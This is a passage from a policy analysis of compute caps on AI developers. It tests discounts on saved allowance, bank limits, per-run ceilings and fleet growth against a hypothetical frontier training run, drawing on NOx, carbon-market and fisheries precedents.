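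Trading between cycles can remove even this benefit. If one developer receives its allowance in January and a rival receives an equal one in July, the first can buy whatever the rival hasn't used. Around New Year, it could use two of its own allowances and one of the rival's, a total of 164 fleet-days. Developers would probably trade this way, since RECLAIM's facilities used many opposite-cycle credits in Holland and Moore's data. Fowlie and Perloff used the random assignment to test whether a facility's initial allocation affected its emissions, and found no statistically significant effect. This is consistent with companies buying the credits they weren't given, though it doesn't prove that allocation had no effect.

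### Flow control in the northeastern states

NOx helps form ground-level ozone, which is worst in hot summer weather. In 1999 a group of northeastern states began to cap the NOx that power plants and other large combustion plants could emit between May and September. Companies could bank unused allowances, but the states feared that companies would use a large number of banked allowances in a single hot summer, when electricity demand and ozone levels would both be high. So the states adopted a discount called progressive flow control.

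EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) sets out the rule. After each season, the agency added up all the banked allowances in the region. If the total exceeded 10% of the next season's budget, the agency calculated

full-value share = (0.10 × regional budget) ÷ regional bank.

Each company could use that share of its banked allowances at one allowance per ton, but had to surrender two allowances for each ton covered by the rest. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra electricity fossil-fuel plants might have to generate if nuclear plants were out of service.

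For the 2007 season, the regional budget was 527,501 allowances and the bank was 217,396. The share of banked allowances that could be used at full value was 10% of the budget divided by the bank (52,750 ÷ 217,396), or about 24%. In EPA's (2007) example, a company with 1,000 banked allowances could use 240 at full value and 760 at half value, enough to cover 620 tons.

The number of full-value allowances in the region was always 10% of the budget, however large the bank, because the share shrank as the bank grew. With a budget Q and a bank B, savings could add at most

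0.10Q + (B − 0.10Q) ÷ 2 = 0.5B + 0.05Q

tons to a season's emissions. In 2007 that was about 135,000 tons, or 26% of the budget. Without the discount it would have been 41%. Flow control therefore reduced the worst case substantially but did not fix a maximum, because each further allowance in the bank still covered half a ton.

### What companies did under the discount

In 2003 a larger federal program replaced the northeastern one and eventually covered 20 states and the District of Columbia. It kept flow control, which could apply from 2005. The table combines figures from both programs. For the later years, EPA, EPA (2008) and EPA (2009) give the number of extra allowances the agency deducted. The last column doubles that number because one of every two allowances surrendered at the two-for-one rate was extra.

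| Season | Bank before the season | Share at full value | Allowances surrendered at two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |
| 2006 | about 195,000 | 27% | 3,900 |
| 2007 | 217,396 | 24% | 5,252 |
| 2008 | 236,584 | 22% | 2,658 |

The bank exceeded the 10% threshold by a wide margin in all six seasons and kept growing. Companies as a group emitted less than the budget allowed, so they had no need to draw on it. They never used a large bank all at once in a single summer, which is the situation flow control was meant for. EPA concluded that the rule had little effect on emissions up to 2002, so the rule is largely untested against a deliberate surge.

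Some companies nevertheless accepted half value, most of them because their allowances were about to expire. The northeastern program ended after the 2002 season. Its states had agreed to exchange some banked allowances for allowances in the new program, but none would accept those from 1999. Pennsylvania also excluded allowances from 2000, and Maryland accepted no banked allowances. These excluded allowances made up about 90% of the 26,505 that companies surrendered at two for one. In 2002, companies used 6,953 of the 1999 allowances at half value and 6,138 at full value, leaving only 566 to lapse.

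Discounting saved allowances does not prevent a rush before they expire, because using them at half value is still better than losing them. If saved compute allowances counted for half and then expired, a developer with 50 old fleet-days left in December would still have a reason to use them for 25 fleet-days of research.

The remaining 2,600 or so two-for-one allowances are harder to explain. Banked allowances sold for only about $150 to $250 less than current ones. If a current allowance cost $1,000, a company could sell two banked ones for $750 to $850 each, buy one current allowance and keep $500 to $700. Many companies apparently thought such small gains weren't worth the trouble. Half of the transactions involved about six allowances or fewer. Industrial plants produced nearly 6% of emissions but surrendered about a quarter of these allowances, possibly because they had less trading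 experience.

The discount applied only when a company used an allowance for compliance, not when it sold one. If compute allowances were tradable, a developer planning a surge could likewise swap its old allowances for a rival's current ones and pay only the difference in price.

### The discount applied to a frontier run

Suppose a developer has saved two years' allowance, or about 110 fleet-days. The regulator issues 0.15 fleet-days of new allowance each day, and the developer uses it at full value on the day it arrives. If the regulator issued allowance annually instead, the developer could still finish the run in 80 days across New Year without any savings, and so would never face the discount.

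With daily issue and no discount, an 80-day run at full speed uses 12 fleet-days of new allowance and 68 of savings. If each saved fleet-day covers only a fraction d of a fleet-day, savings of B cover dB, and the run takes

(80 − dB) ÷ 0.15 days,

again with a minimum of 80. At two for one, the 110 saved fleet-days cover about 55. The developer runs at full speed for 64 days, exhausts its savings and continues at 15% of the fleet for another 104. The run takes about 168 days.

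Under flow control, 10% of the annual allowance is 5.5 fleet-days, so about 5% of the savings keep full value. The 110 saved fleet-days cover

5.5 + (109.5 − 5.5) ÷ 2 = 57.5

fleet-days of research, and the run takes about 150 days. The last column of the table shows how long a developer would have to save, doing no capability research, before it could finish the run in 80 days.

| Rule for saved allowance | Research covered by the savings (fleet-days) | Time for the frontier run | Saving needed for an 80-day run |
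|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 110 | 80 days | 1.2 years |
| Flow control | 57 | 150 days | 2.4 years |
| Two for one | 55 | 168 days | 2.5 years |
| Three for one | 37 | 290 days | 3.7 years |
| Four for one | 27 | 351 days | 5.0 years |
| No value | 0 | 533 days | Not possible |

This developer needs only 68 of its 110 saved fleet-days, so a discount that made each one worth 0.75 of a current fleet-day would not slow the run. The run slows only when a saved fleet-day is worth less than about 0.62 of a current one. If the developer had to use two saved fleet-days in place of each current one, the run would still take less than half the 390 days it takes under a rolling one-year window. Epoch AI doubts that training is worthwhile beyond nine months, and stretching the run past that point would take a discount of about 2.8 saved fleet-days for each current one.

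The discount does more to reduce the total amount of research. To run at full speed for 80 days under a two-for-one discount, the developer must save 136 fleet-days and lose half of them. Over the two and a half years of saving and the run itself, it uses an average of about 8% of its fleet instead of 15%. A developer might decide the run isn't worth the lost research if it expects the race to last many years, but might accept the loss if it expects the next model to be decisive.

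Flow control penalizes ordinary interruptions less than a flat two-for-one discount does. A developer that loses two weeks to a hardware failure falls 2.1 fleet-days behind, well below the 5.5 fleet-days (about 36 days of allowance) that trigger the discount, so it can recover all of the lost time. A flat discount could offer a similar exemption by leaving allowance at full value for its first month. With that exemption, the frontier run would take about 153 days.

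### One developer saving while its rivals spend

The 150-day figure assumes that the regulator calculates the full-value share separately for each developer. The northeastern states calculated it from the total allowances banked across the region, and doing the same under a compute rule would make a large difference.

Suppose one of six equal-sized developers has saved two years' allowance and the other five have saved nothing. The annual budget for all six is about 329 fleet-days, and 10% of that is 33. The saver can use all 33 at full value, because no other developer has savings to use, and its remaining 77 saved fleet-days at half value. Its savings therefore cover 71 fleet-days, more than the 68 it needs, so it finishes the run in 80 days, the same as with no discount. If all six had saved equally, each would need about 150 days.

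Using the regional total was reasonable for ozone because the states wanted to limit the combined emissions drifting across the region. An AI regulator, however, may want to prevent a single developer from running far ahead of the others. When EPA designed the federal program, it considered calculating a separate ratio for each source, but it kept the regional version partly to minimize disruption for companies already used to it, which would not be a concern in a new compute law.

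A separate ratio would also be easier to plan around. Under the regional formula, a company didn't know what discount would apply to its savings until every other company had decided how much to bank. EPA considered this one of the rule's drawbacks.

### Announcing a discount in advance

Suppose a legislature announces on 1 January that saved compute will lose half its value on 1 July. A developer with 110 saved fleet-days can avoid the loss by using them before July. It can start the frontier run at once and finish on 21 March. If it then keeps its whole fleet on research, its savings last until about 9 May. The rule was meant to stretch the run to 168 days, but it would give the developer a reason to start immediately.

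A rule change in the NOx program created the opposite incentive, to delay using allowances. EPA's *NOx Budget Trading Program* (2006) records that in March 2005 the agency issued a rule that would end flow control in 2009 and let companies use their old allowances at full value. EPA reported that the market expected most banked allowances to stay unused until 2009, and thought this might explain why their 2006 price did not reflect the discount. The bank reached 273,208 allowances by the end of 2008. EPA attributed some of this growth to the coming end of flow control, though companies were also preparing for tighter limits.

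The regulator then transferred the old allowances to the new program, where, according to EPA, companies could use them without restrictions or time limits. Under a compute program, promising to lift a discount on saved allowances later would encourage developers to save until that date, and several might then increase their compute use sharply at the same time.

The simplest way to avoid a rush at the start is to include the discount in the original law, before any developer has savings. If a legislature adds one later, it can limit the discount to allowance issued after the announcement. Developers then have no reason to use their older savings quickly, but those savings keep their full value, and developers could still use them in a surge. Discounting existing savings on the day of the announcement would avoid this problem, unless the plan had leaked, but developers would learn not to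 trust the value of anything they save in future.

A discount applied every New Year still gives developers a reason to use up allowances in December, though a weaker one than full expiry would. If a developer has 20 fleet-days left on 31 December and the regulator halves them overnight, the developer loses 10. It is therefore better off running an experiment before the year ends if the experiment is worth more than half as much as next year's best use of the same allowance. Brokers told EPA that flow control gave companies a reason to act on a surplus, while unrestricted banking did not.

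The regulator can spread this loss over the year by reducing savings slightly every day. If savings lose half their value over each year, a developer that does no capability research accumulates

79 × (1 − 0.5^y)

fleet-days in y years. After two years it has about 59, and the frontier run takes about 162 days, allowing for the value that its savings lose during the run. It would have to save for about 3.8 years to finish in 80 days, compared with 2.5 years under a one-off discount of two for one. There is no annual date on which a large part of its savings loses value.

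Better algorithms can offset the loss even when saved allowances lose half their value each year. If algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result each year, what remains is still enough to reach the same capability as when the developer saved it. A one-off discount favours the developer more, because the savings lose no further value after the discount and can produce more capability each year as algorithms improve.

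## Limits on the size of the bank

Discounting means that a developer must save more allowance for a surge of a given size, but it can still surge if it saves for long enough. A bank limit caps how much it can save. Once a developer holds the maximum, it loses any further allowance that it doesn't use.

### The token bucket

Computer networks face a similar problem over fractions of a second. Users send data in bursts, and a large burst can overload a link even when the user's average rate is modest. Engineers often limit bursts with a token bucket. Tokens enter the bucket at a steady rate r, the bucket holds at most B tokens, and the user uses one token for each unit of data sent. When the bucket is full, new tokens are discarded. A user who has been quiet for a while can send a burst of size B, but must then slow down to the rate r.

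Cruz (1995), in *Quality of Service Guarantees*, gave a general form of a bound that he had introduced in 1991. He called traffic "b-smooth" if the amount sent over any interval of length t never exceeds b(t). For a token bucket,

b(t) = B + rt,

because the user starts with at most B tokens and receives rt more during the interval. The bound holds for every interval, so there is no boundary to exploit. It also holds whatever the user is trying to do. Parekh and Gallager (1991), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, combined this kind of limit (under its other common name, the leaky bucket) with a scheme for sharing each link, and could then guarantee throughput and delay even in the worst case. A compute regulator needs a guarantee of the same kind, since it can't know in advance which developers plan to race.

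In the worked example, r is 0.15 fleet-days a day. If B is 10% of a year's allowance, or about 5.5 fleet-days, a developer with a full bank can put its whole fleet on capability research for

B ÷ (1 − r) = 6.4 days,

slightly longer than 5.5 because new allowance arrives while it works. The frontier run takes

(80 − B) ÷ r = 497 days,

compared with 533 at a steady rate. If B is a full year's allowance, the developer can work at full speed for 64 days and finish the run in about 168.

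A full-year bank is far looser than a rolling one-year window because it refills while the developer draws on it. Over 365 days, the developer can use 110 fleet-days, which is its full bank plus a year of new allowance. The bank has to be smaller than about 39 fleet-days, or eight and a half months' allowance, for the frontier run to take longer than the nine months that Epoch AI considers worthwhile.

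If the allowance never changes and developers use the oldest part first, a limit of B has the same effect as letting each day's allowance expire after B ÷ r days. When a developer's fleet grows, the most it can save grows with it under a fixed expiry time, but a limit in chip-hours stays the same until the regulator raises it.

Cruz's definition allows b to be any function that never decreases, so a regulator can also limit how fast developers use their banked allowance. With a full-year bank and a ceiling of 30% of the fleet, the developer's use over t days can't exceed the smaller of 0.30t and 55 + 0.15t. The ceiling lengthens the frontier run from 168 days to 267. With a bank of 5.5 fleet-days, the same ceiling prevents the six-day burst but leaves the run at 497 days, because a developer with so little saved has to wait for new allowance anyway.

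### Why the size of each installment matters

A legislator could easily mistake a limit on carry-over for a limit on the bank. For example, a law could issue the whole year's allowance of 55 fleet-days on 1 January and let developers carry over no more than 10% of it, or 5.5 fleet-days. A developer that enters the year with the full carry-over and does no research until September would then have 60 fleet-days to use by 31 December, and it would receive another 55 the next day. It could work at full speed for 115 days, using 2.1 years' allowance. With no carry-over, the maximum would still be 110 days.

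In general, if a developer can carry over a share k of its annual allowance A, the largest surge is

(2 + k) × A.

The limit controls only the smallest of the three parts. Applying it to everything a developer holds, including the current year's allowance, doesn't solve the problem if the regulator issues allowance once a year. A limit of 55 fleet-days still permits the 110-day surge across New Year, and under a limit of 5.5 fleet-days the developer loses nine-tenths of its allowance as soon as it is issued.

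The regulator therefore has to issue the allowance in small installments. The table assumes that a developer can carry over at most 5.5 fleet-days from each installment date to the next.

| Allowance issued | Largest surge at full speed | Shortest time for the 80 fleet-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 115 days | 80 days |
| Quarterly | 33 days | 390 days |
| Monthly | 15 days | 468 days |
| Every two weeks | 10 days | 485 days |
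| Daily | 6 days | 497 days |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to quarterly installments. Fortnightly installments would match the timing of the reports that Dean and Larsen propose, and would shorten the run by only 12 days compared with daily issue. The regulator should also start every developer with an empty bank, so that none can begin the program with a burst it hadn't saved for.

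### Limits on what one company can hold

California limits how many carbon allowances any one company can hold, mainly to stop a company from cornering the market. CARB, the California Air Resources Board, sets the limit by a formula:

holding limit = 0.1 × base + 0.025 × (annual budget − base),

where the base is 25 million allowances. A company can therefore hold a tenth of the first 25 million allowances and a fortieth of the rest. On California's own 2027 budget of 225.6 million, that comes to about 7.5 million, or 3.3% of the budget. The actual limit is higher because CARB counts the budgets of all the linked programs, and California's market is linked to Québec's.

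The holding limit shrinks much more slowly than the market. At California's planned 2045 budget of 30.3 million allowances, the formula would give a limit of 2.6 million, or 8.7% of the budget. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), this year's rule changes remove about 118 million allowances from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. This cut of roughly 30 million a year lowers the holding limit by only about 0.7 million.

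CARB groups all allowances from the current and earlier years under one limit, and sets a separate limit for each future year. In 2018, for example, one limit covered a company's allowances from 2013 to 2018, and separate limits covered its allowances for 2019, 2020 and 2021. A compute regulator that issued allowances years ahead would have to set similar limits or ensure that nobody could use an allowance before the year it was issued for.

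If six equal developers shared an annual budget of 329 fleet-days, a limit of 3.3% of that budget would let each hold about 11 fleet-days, a fifth of its own annual allowance. If allowances were issued daily, the frontier run would take about 460 days. A uniform limit like this is looser for small companies. A developer with a fleet a tenth as large as the others' could hold two years' allowance, although its surge would also be a tenth of the size.

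CARB enforces the limit partly at auction, where its 2026 regulation requires the operator to reject any bid that would take the bidder over its holding limit. Companies under common ownership must divide one limit between them, so a company can't multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries. Compute rules would need the same provision, since a developer could easily set up an affiliate to hold its saved allowances.

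California also exempts many of the allowances that a company sets aside to cover its own emissions. The exemption makes sense when the worry is market manipulation, but a similar exemption would defeat a compute limit, because the regulator wants to restrain the developer's own use.

If allowance can be traded, a developer could also get around a limit on holdings by buying allowance each morning and using it the same day. In 80 days the six developers together receive 72 fleet-days, and full banks of 5.5 each add another 33. One developer could buy enough of this to do the frontier run at full speed without ever holding more than 5.5 fleet-days. Rivals in a race might refuse to sell, but a developer that was short of money or had fallen behind might agree.

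The regulator could make allowances non-transferable or limit purchases as well as holdings. In California, a company with emissions to cover can buy at most 25% of the allowances offered at an auction, and a company that only trades allowances can buy at most 4%. If a compute regulator sold all six developers' allowance at daily auctions and allowed no resale, the 25% limit would let one developer buy 0.225 fleet-days a day. With 5.5 fleet-days banked, it would need about 331 days for the run.

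### Limits on what passes to the next period

Fisheries regulators commonly limit carry-over instead of total holdings. New Zealand lets most fishers carry up to 10% of their unused catch entitlement into the next fishing year. EU law sets a 10% limit for many of the quotas it gives member states. Since these quotas are annual, a fleet could in principle catch 2.1 years' quota in the months around the boundary between two years.

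That risk is smaller in fisheries, where weather, seasons and the number of boats limit how fast a fleet can fish. Carry-over also has a biological justification there, because many uncaught fish survive until the next year and some breed. Unused chip-hours can't be saved, so a developer that carries allowance forward isn't drawing on a stock that its earlier restraint preserved.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, limited the carryover of some emission units but not others, which influenced which units countries saved much more than how many. Each industrialized country with a target received an "assigned amount" of units for 2008 to 2012 and could also acquire credits from two kinds of project that reduced emissions elsewhere. It could carry over credits from each kind only up to 2.5% of its assigned amount, but it could carry over any number of its assigned units. Because credits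 and assigned units each covered one ton of emissions, a country with more project credits than it could carry over could use those first and save its assigned units.

A compute law might create a similar loophole if it gave developers extra allowance for passing a safety review, as Calero's proposal for a higher cap would. If the bank limit covered only the ordinary allowance, a developer would use that first and save the extra, so the limit has to apply to both combined.

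Kyoto's members adopted a different kind of control for the years after 2012. Each country's old assigned units went into a separate reserve, which it could use only if its emissions exceeded its new assigned amount. It could also buy units from other countries' reserves, up to 2% of its own earlier assigned amount. The purchase limit did not reduce the existing surplus, but it restricted how much of it could move to countries that needed it.

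A rule could likewise let developers save any amount but limit how fast they draw on it. If a developer could withdraw at most 5.5 fleet-days in any 365 days, it could withdraw that much at the start of the frontier run and again a year later. The run would take about 460 days, however much the developer had saved.

### Correcting the surplus of a whole market

Carbon regulators often don't limit individual holdings and instead respond to a large surplus by issuing fewer allowances later. The EU has done this since 2019 through its Market Stability Reserve. Every year the European Commission calculates the surplus, which is roughly the number of allowances issued since 2008, minus those placed in the reserve and those needed to cover emissions over the same period. The surplus determines how the next auctions change, according to the thresholds in the Commission's *Publication of the total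 number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

| Surplus | Change to auctions over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

At 1,096 million, the first two rules both withdraw about 263 million allowances. Between the two upper thresholds, each additional allowance that companies save removes one from later auctions. If the reserve holds more than 400 million, the Commission cancels the excess. It has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances this way since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

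The reserve has reduced the surplus. At the start of 2013, companies held about 1.75 billion spare allowances. The surplus was 1.148 billion at the end of 2024 and 1.023 billion a year later. During 2025, the reserve took in about 270 million allowances. If governments had auctioned these and emissions had not changed, the surplus would have risen to about 1.29 billion. These figures cover the stock of allowances and do not measure how evenly any company emitted.

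In April 2026, the European Commission proposed ending the cancellations, which would let the reserve keep the allowances as a buffer (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). Parliament and the member states agreed in October to continue cancelling allowances, but only above a threshold of 700 million. Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, after the Council's representative had committed to endorsing it (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The adopted text gives a possible shortage of allowances in the late 2030s and early 2040s as the reason for the larger reserve.

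A second proposal, from July, would make the reserve withdraw allowances more slowly. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) reports that the intake rate would fall from 24% to 12% in 2028 and the upper threshold from 1,096 million to 947 million allowances. All the thresholds would shrink by 4% a year from 2029 to keep pace with the falling cap. Applied to the 2025 surplus, the proposed rule would withdraw about 123 million allowances instead of 190 million.

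A compute regulator that kept withdrawn allowances in a reserve could expect similar pressure to release them. A token bucket avoids this pressure because the regulator never issues allowances that would take the bank over its limit.

RGGI has made three corrections for banked allowances. The schedules in New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 6 §§ 242-5.2* set the state's share of the first two at about 22 million and 32 million allowances, deducted over the years to 2020. For the third, RGGI (2021) calculated that private holders had banked 95,451,650 allowances from 2009 to 2020, and the states cut their combined budgets for 2021 to 2025 by that amount. Carbon Pulse's *RGGI states to cut 19 mln allowances from annual CO2 budgets* (2021) put the first year's cut at nearly 16%. IETA's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) at a Glance* (2025) shows that by 2024 the correction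 had lowered the cap from 84.1 million tons to 69.4 million.

If emissions had matched the original caps, companies would have used up the bank by the end of 2025. Instead, they still had about 67 million spare allowances that summer, which Resources' *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Will See Improvements* attributes to the earlier fall in emissions. The correction was also temporary, and the cap is back up to 78.5 million for 2026, according to RGGI.

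### Why a market-wide correction does not stop one developer

The EU and RGGI corrections reduce everyone's later allowances but don't reduce what a company has already banked. Suppose again that one of six equal developers has banked two years' allowance, or 110 fleet-days, and the others have banked nothing. If the regulator cuts the next year's issue by 24% of the total bank, each developer receives about 4.4 fleet-days less. The saver still has its 110 banked fleet-days. With daily issue, it needs 69 of them for the frontier run instead of 68, and still finishes in 80 days.

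The correction may even help the saver. If the regulator follows RGGI and deducts the full 110 fleet-days over five years, each of the six developers loses about 18. The saver's five rivals therefore lose five-sixths of the total, although only the saver can use the bank. In a race, that would be a reason to save more. RGGI's power companies have much less reason to do this, because most of them buy their allowances in a common market and gain little from slowing one another down.

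Another weakness is the delay between counting the bank and withdrawing allowances. The EU published its count for 31 December 2025 on 1 June 2026, and the resulting withdrawals run from September 2026 to August 2027. A developer that finished saving allowances on 31 December could have started the frontier run the next day and completed it on 21 March, more than two months before the count was published.

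A limit on each developer's bank, by contrast, also limits the total. If six developers can hold 5.5 fleet-days each, they can't hold more than 33 between them. A market-wide correction is still useful if the regulator has set every allowance too high. The total bank will then grow quickly, and the regulator can respond by issuing new allowance more slowly.

### How much banking is enough

The usual arguments for letting developers bank unused allowance are that it removes the reason to waste it at the end of the year, helps them recover from hardware failures and rewards them for holding back early. None of these requires a bank anywhere near a full year's allowance, although rewarding early restraint comes closest.

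Spending by federal agencies gives a rough idea of how much carry-over would prevent a year-end rush. In Liebman and Mahoney's data, last-month spending exceeded an even pace by about 8% of a year's budget, so a 10% carry-over could have held all of the excess. But agencies might have saved more if they had known they could carry money over, so 10% is only a starting point.

If allowances are issued daily, an even smaller bank would be enough, because a developer whose bank is full loses at most 0.15 fleet-days by waiting until the next day. The developer may still run some low-value experiments to avoid losing that amount every day.

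The size needed for quiet periods is easy to calculate. If a developer normally uses its full allowance but drops to a share q of its fleet for T days, it saves

(0.15 − q) × T

fleet-days. A quarter at 10% of the fleet, perhaps while researchers analyze results, saves 4.6 fleet-days, which a limit of 5.5 would accommodate. A quarter at 5% saves 9.1, so the developer would lose 3.6 of them. After a complete stoppage, a bank of 5.5 preserves up to 36 days' allowance, provided that the bank was empty when the stoppage began. A developer that always keeps its bank full has no room left for an accident.

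The next table compares different limits under daily issue. It includes the 23 fleet-day run because a bank that barely affects a very large run can make a big difference to an ordinary one.

| Bank limit (fleet-days) | Longest stoppage covered | Longest burst at full speed | 80 fleet-day run | 23 fleet-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 0 days | 533 days | 153 days |
| 2.1 (two weeks' allowance) | 14 days | 2.5 days | 519 days | 139 days |
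| 5.5 (10% of a year's) | 36 days | 6.4 days | 497 days | 117 days |
| 13.7 (three months') | 91 days | 16 days | 442 days | 62 days |
| 27.4 (six months') | 182 days | 32 days | 351 days | 23 days |
| 54.8 (one year's) | 365 days | 64 days | 168 days | 23 days |

A bank of 10% shortens the large run by 7% but the ordinary run by almost a quarter. A three-month bank shortens the ordinary run by more than half, and with a bank of about 20 fleet-days the cap doesn't slow that run at all. A limit between two and five weeks' allowance therefore seems a reasonable starting point. It covers most hardware failures and modest swings in research while keeping both runs fairly close to the intended pace. A regulator with good records of how long outages last could set the limit more precisely.

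A bank this small does little to reward early restraint. A developer that stops capability research for three months to investigate a safety problem leaves 13.7 fleet-days unused and can bank only 5.5 of them. It might reasonably conclude that stopping for more than five weeks is a mistake. A defender of larger banks could add that a developer that slows down first deserves some protection against rivals that don't.

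But saving compute is rewarded by letting the developer use more of it later, possibly when slowing down matters most. The regulator can keep the reward and remove most of the danger by slowly returning any savings above the bank's limit. In this example, the other 8.2 fleet-days could go into a second account that releases all of them evenly over the following year, raising the developer's daily allowance from 15% to about 17% of its fleet. Even if the developer started an ordinary 23 fleet-day run with its main bank full, the run would take about 102 days, compared with 62 if it could draw on all 13.7 saved fleet-days at once.

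## Testing the designs on a frontier training run

At a steady 15% of its fleet, the developer in the worked example would use 13.5 fleet-days in 90 days and would need 533 days to complete the 80 fleet-day run. The table below shows how far each design lets it depart from that pace.

To compare waste, suppose the developer normally uses its full allowance but has one quiet quarter, in which capability research takes only 5% of the fleet and 9.1 fleet-days of the allowance go unused. The fourth column shows how much of that the developer can never use, even if it catches up as fast as the rule permits. The last two designs are combinations that cap each training run at 25 fleet-days.

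| Design | Most usable in any 90 days (fleet-days) | Shortest time for the 80 fleet-day run | Lost after a quiet quarter (fleet-days) | Data the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 90 | 80 days | None, or 9.1 if the quiet quarter ends the year | Yearly total; dates of jobs near New Year |
| Calendar quarter | 27 | 390 days | 9.1 | Quarterly totals; dates of jobs near each boundary |
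| Rolling year | 55 | 390 days | None | Daily use |
| Nested windows (30% in 14 days, 15% in 365) | 29 | 449 days | None | Daily use |
| Three-year period, 1.5 times the average in any three months | 21 | 292 days | None, unless the period is about to end | Daily use; running three-year total |
| Daily issue, savings at half value | 68 | 168 days | 4.6 | Daily use; savings balance |
| Daily issue, bank of 5.5 | 19 | 497 days | 3.6 | Daily use; bank balance |
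| Bank of 5.5 and a run ceiling | 19 | Not permitted | 3.6 | The same, and which jobs belong to each run |
| Nested windows and a run ceiling | 29 | Not permitted | None | The same, and which jobs belong to each run |

The half-value row is for a developer that has saved two years' allowance. After two and a half years of saving, the developer could finish the run in 80 days.

A regulator who looked at only one of these columns could choose badly. The run takes 390 days under both calendar quarters and a rolling year, but the rolling year permits twice as much research in 90 days. The three-year design permits less research in 90 days than the nested windows do, but the developer finishes the run five months sooner because it can stay at the ceiling for two years.

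The small bank is the tightest design on both measures, but under it the developer loses 3.6 fleet-days after the quiet quarter, or about 7% of a year's allowance. The developer loses nothing under nested windows, so a regulator choosing between the two has to decide whether avoiding that loss is worth permitting 29 fleet-days in 90 days instead of 19.

The second and third columns are calculated from the wording of each rule. They hold whatever the developer intends, provided its logs are accurate and its fleet stays the same size. The quiet quarter is only an example, and a developer with more uneven research would lose more.

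### A ceiling on any single run

Under all the limits on total use, the developer can choose how to use its allowance. Calero estimates that final training runs take about a tenth of a company's research compute, and most of the rest goes on experiments, data generation and failed attempts. A developer under a cap could change that mix. The next table shows how a year's compute is divided before the cap, when research takes 64% of the fleet, and three ways to divide the allowance afterwards.

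| Use of a year's research compute | Final runs (fleet-days) | All other research (fleet-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 23 | 210 |
| Under the cap, same mix | 5.5 | 49 |
| Under the cap, final run kept at its old size | 23 | 31 |
| Under the cap, everything in one run | 55 | 0 |

The cap cuts research compute by about three-quarters, but the developer can still make the final run more than twice as large as before. The immediate effect is to leave less compute for experiments. Calero therefore expects limits on research compute to bring benefits only in the medium to long term, and adds the ceiling on single runs to control what a developer can achieve through scale alone in the short term.

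Putting all its compute into one run would be risky for a developer, since it would have none left to test its methods first. But a developer with several untried improvements might accept that risk for a year. The one-tenth figure is also uncertain. Calero bases it on a single estimate, with only some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies, and notes that the ratio could change.

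A ceiling of 25 fleet-days allows the old 23 fleet-day run but not the 80 fleet-day one. Its effect is clearest over nine months, about the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. Without the ceiling, a developer could use 47 fleet-days on one model in that time under the small bank, or 55 under the nested windows, and the ceiling roughly halves both figures.

The ceiling does not slow a run of the permitted size. A 25 fleet-day run takes at least 130 days with the small bank and 74 days with the nested windows, the same as it would without the ceiling. Under a rolling year it could take 25 days. The ceiling can therefore supplement a limit on the rate of use but can't replace one.

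The ceiling also works only if the regulator defines what counts as one run. A developer could train for 25 fleet-days, save the model, and start what it calls a new run from the saved copy. Four such runs would deliver the forbidden 80 fleet-days in 497 or 449 days, the same time as without a ceiling. As with minimum gaps between runs, the regulator has to count runs that build on one another as a single run. The count should also include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

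The log Larsen and Dean propose leaves the model field blank for research jobs, but an auditor would need to know which saved model a job started from and which one it produced.

If earlier models count towards the ceiling, a developer can never improve a family of models further once it has used its 25 fleet-days, and has to start again from scratch. A ceiling that rises on a schedule avoids this, and Calero favours limits that rise at a rate the regulator can adjust.

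### A fleet that doubles in a year

The comparison so far holds the size of the fleet constant, which makes any cap set as a percentage look better than it is. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how an AI company divides its compute, that a constant share amounts to more compute as the fleet grows.

Suppose that the fleet grows smoothly and doubles every year. Measured in days of the original fleet's work, a steady 15% yields

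79 × (2^y − 1)

fleet-days in the first y years. The developer finishes the 80 fleet-day run in 368 days instead of 533, without any surge. If it starts the same run two years later, it needs 119 days.

After about two years and one month, 15% of the fleet is as much compute as 64% was when the cap began. From then on the developer does as much research as it did before the law, without ever having exceeded its share. If the fleet doubled every six months, as Gan assumes the industry's compute does, the developer would reach that point in just over a year.

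The regulator could instead fix the allowance as an amount of compute. The table shows how long the run would take at a steady rate under three rules. The middle rule uses the growth rate of Nardo's target, 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

| Daily allowance | Run started on the first day | Run started two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the current fleet | 368 days | 119 days |
| 15% of the original fleet, rising 58% a year | 408 days | 188 days |
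| 15% of the original fleet, never rising | 533 days | 533 days |

Fleet growth weakens a run ceiling in the same way if the law states the ceiling in days of the current fleet. A limit of 25 current fleet-days would permit the original 80 fleet-day run after about 20 months. The law should therefore set the ceiling as a fixed number of chip-hours or FLOP.

A fixed amount holds the pace best, but it also leaves companies with more compute to move back into capability research when the law ends, which could cause a spike in progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this a compute overhang. If the cap ended after a developer's total compute had doubled each year for two years, returning to a 64% research share would multiply its research compute by 4.3 under the percentage rule and by 17 under the fixed amount. That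 jump would be larger than any surge the rule had prevented.

The middle rule is a compromise, but a legislator who chose it would have to guess the right growth rate in advance. The percentage rule doesn't require legislators to set a growth rate, which may be why the published proposals use it. Its weakness is that it still relies on an implicit assumption about how fast companies will buy chips.

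### Pooling allowances

A limit on each developer doesn't stop several from combining their allowances. If the law allows trading, one developer can carry out the full-speed run by buying allowances from five others. A ban on trading would not prevent developers from training one model jointly, with each supplying chips and counting its share of the work against its own allowance.

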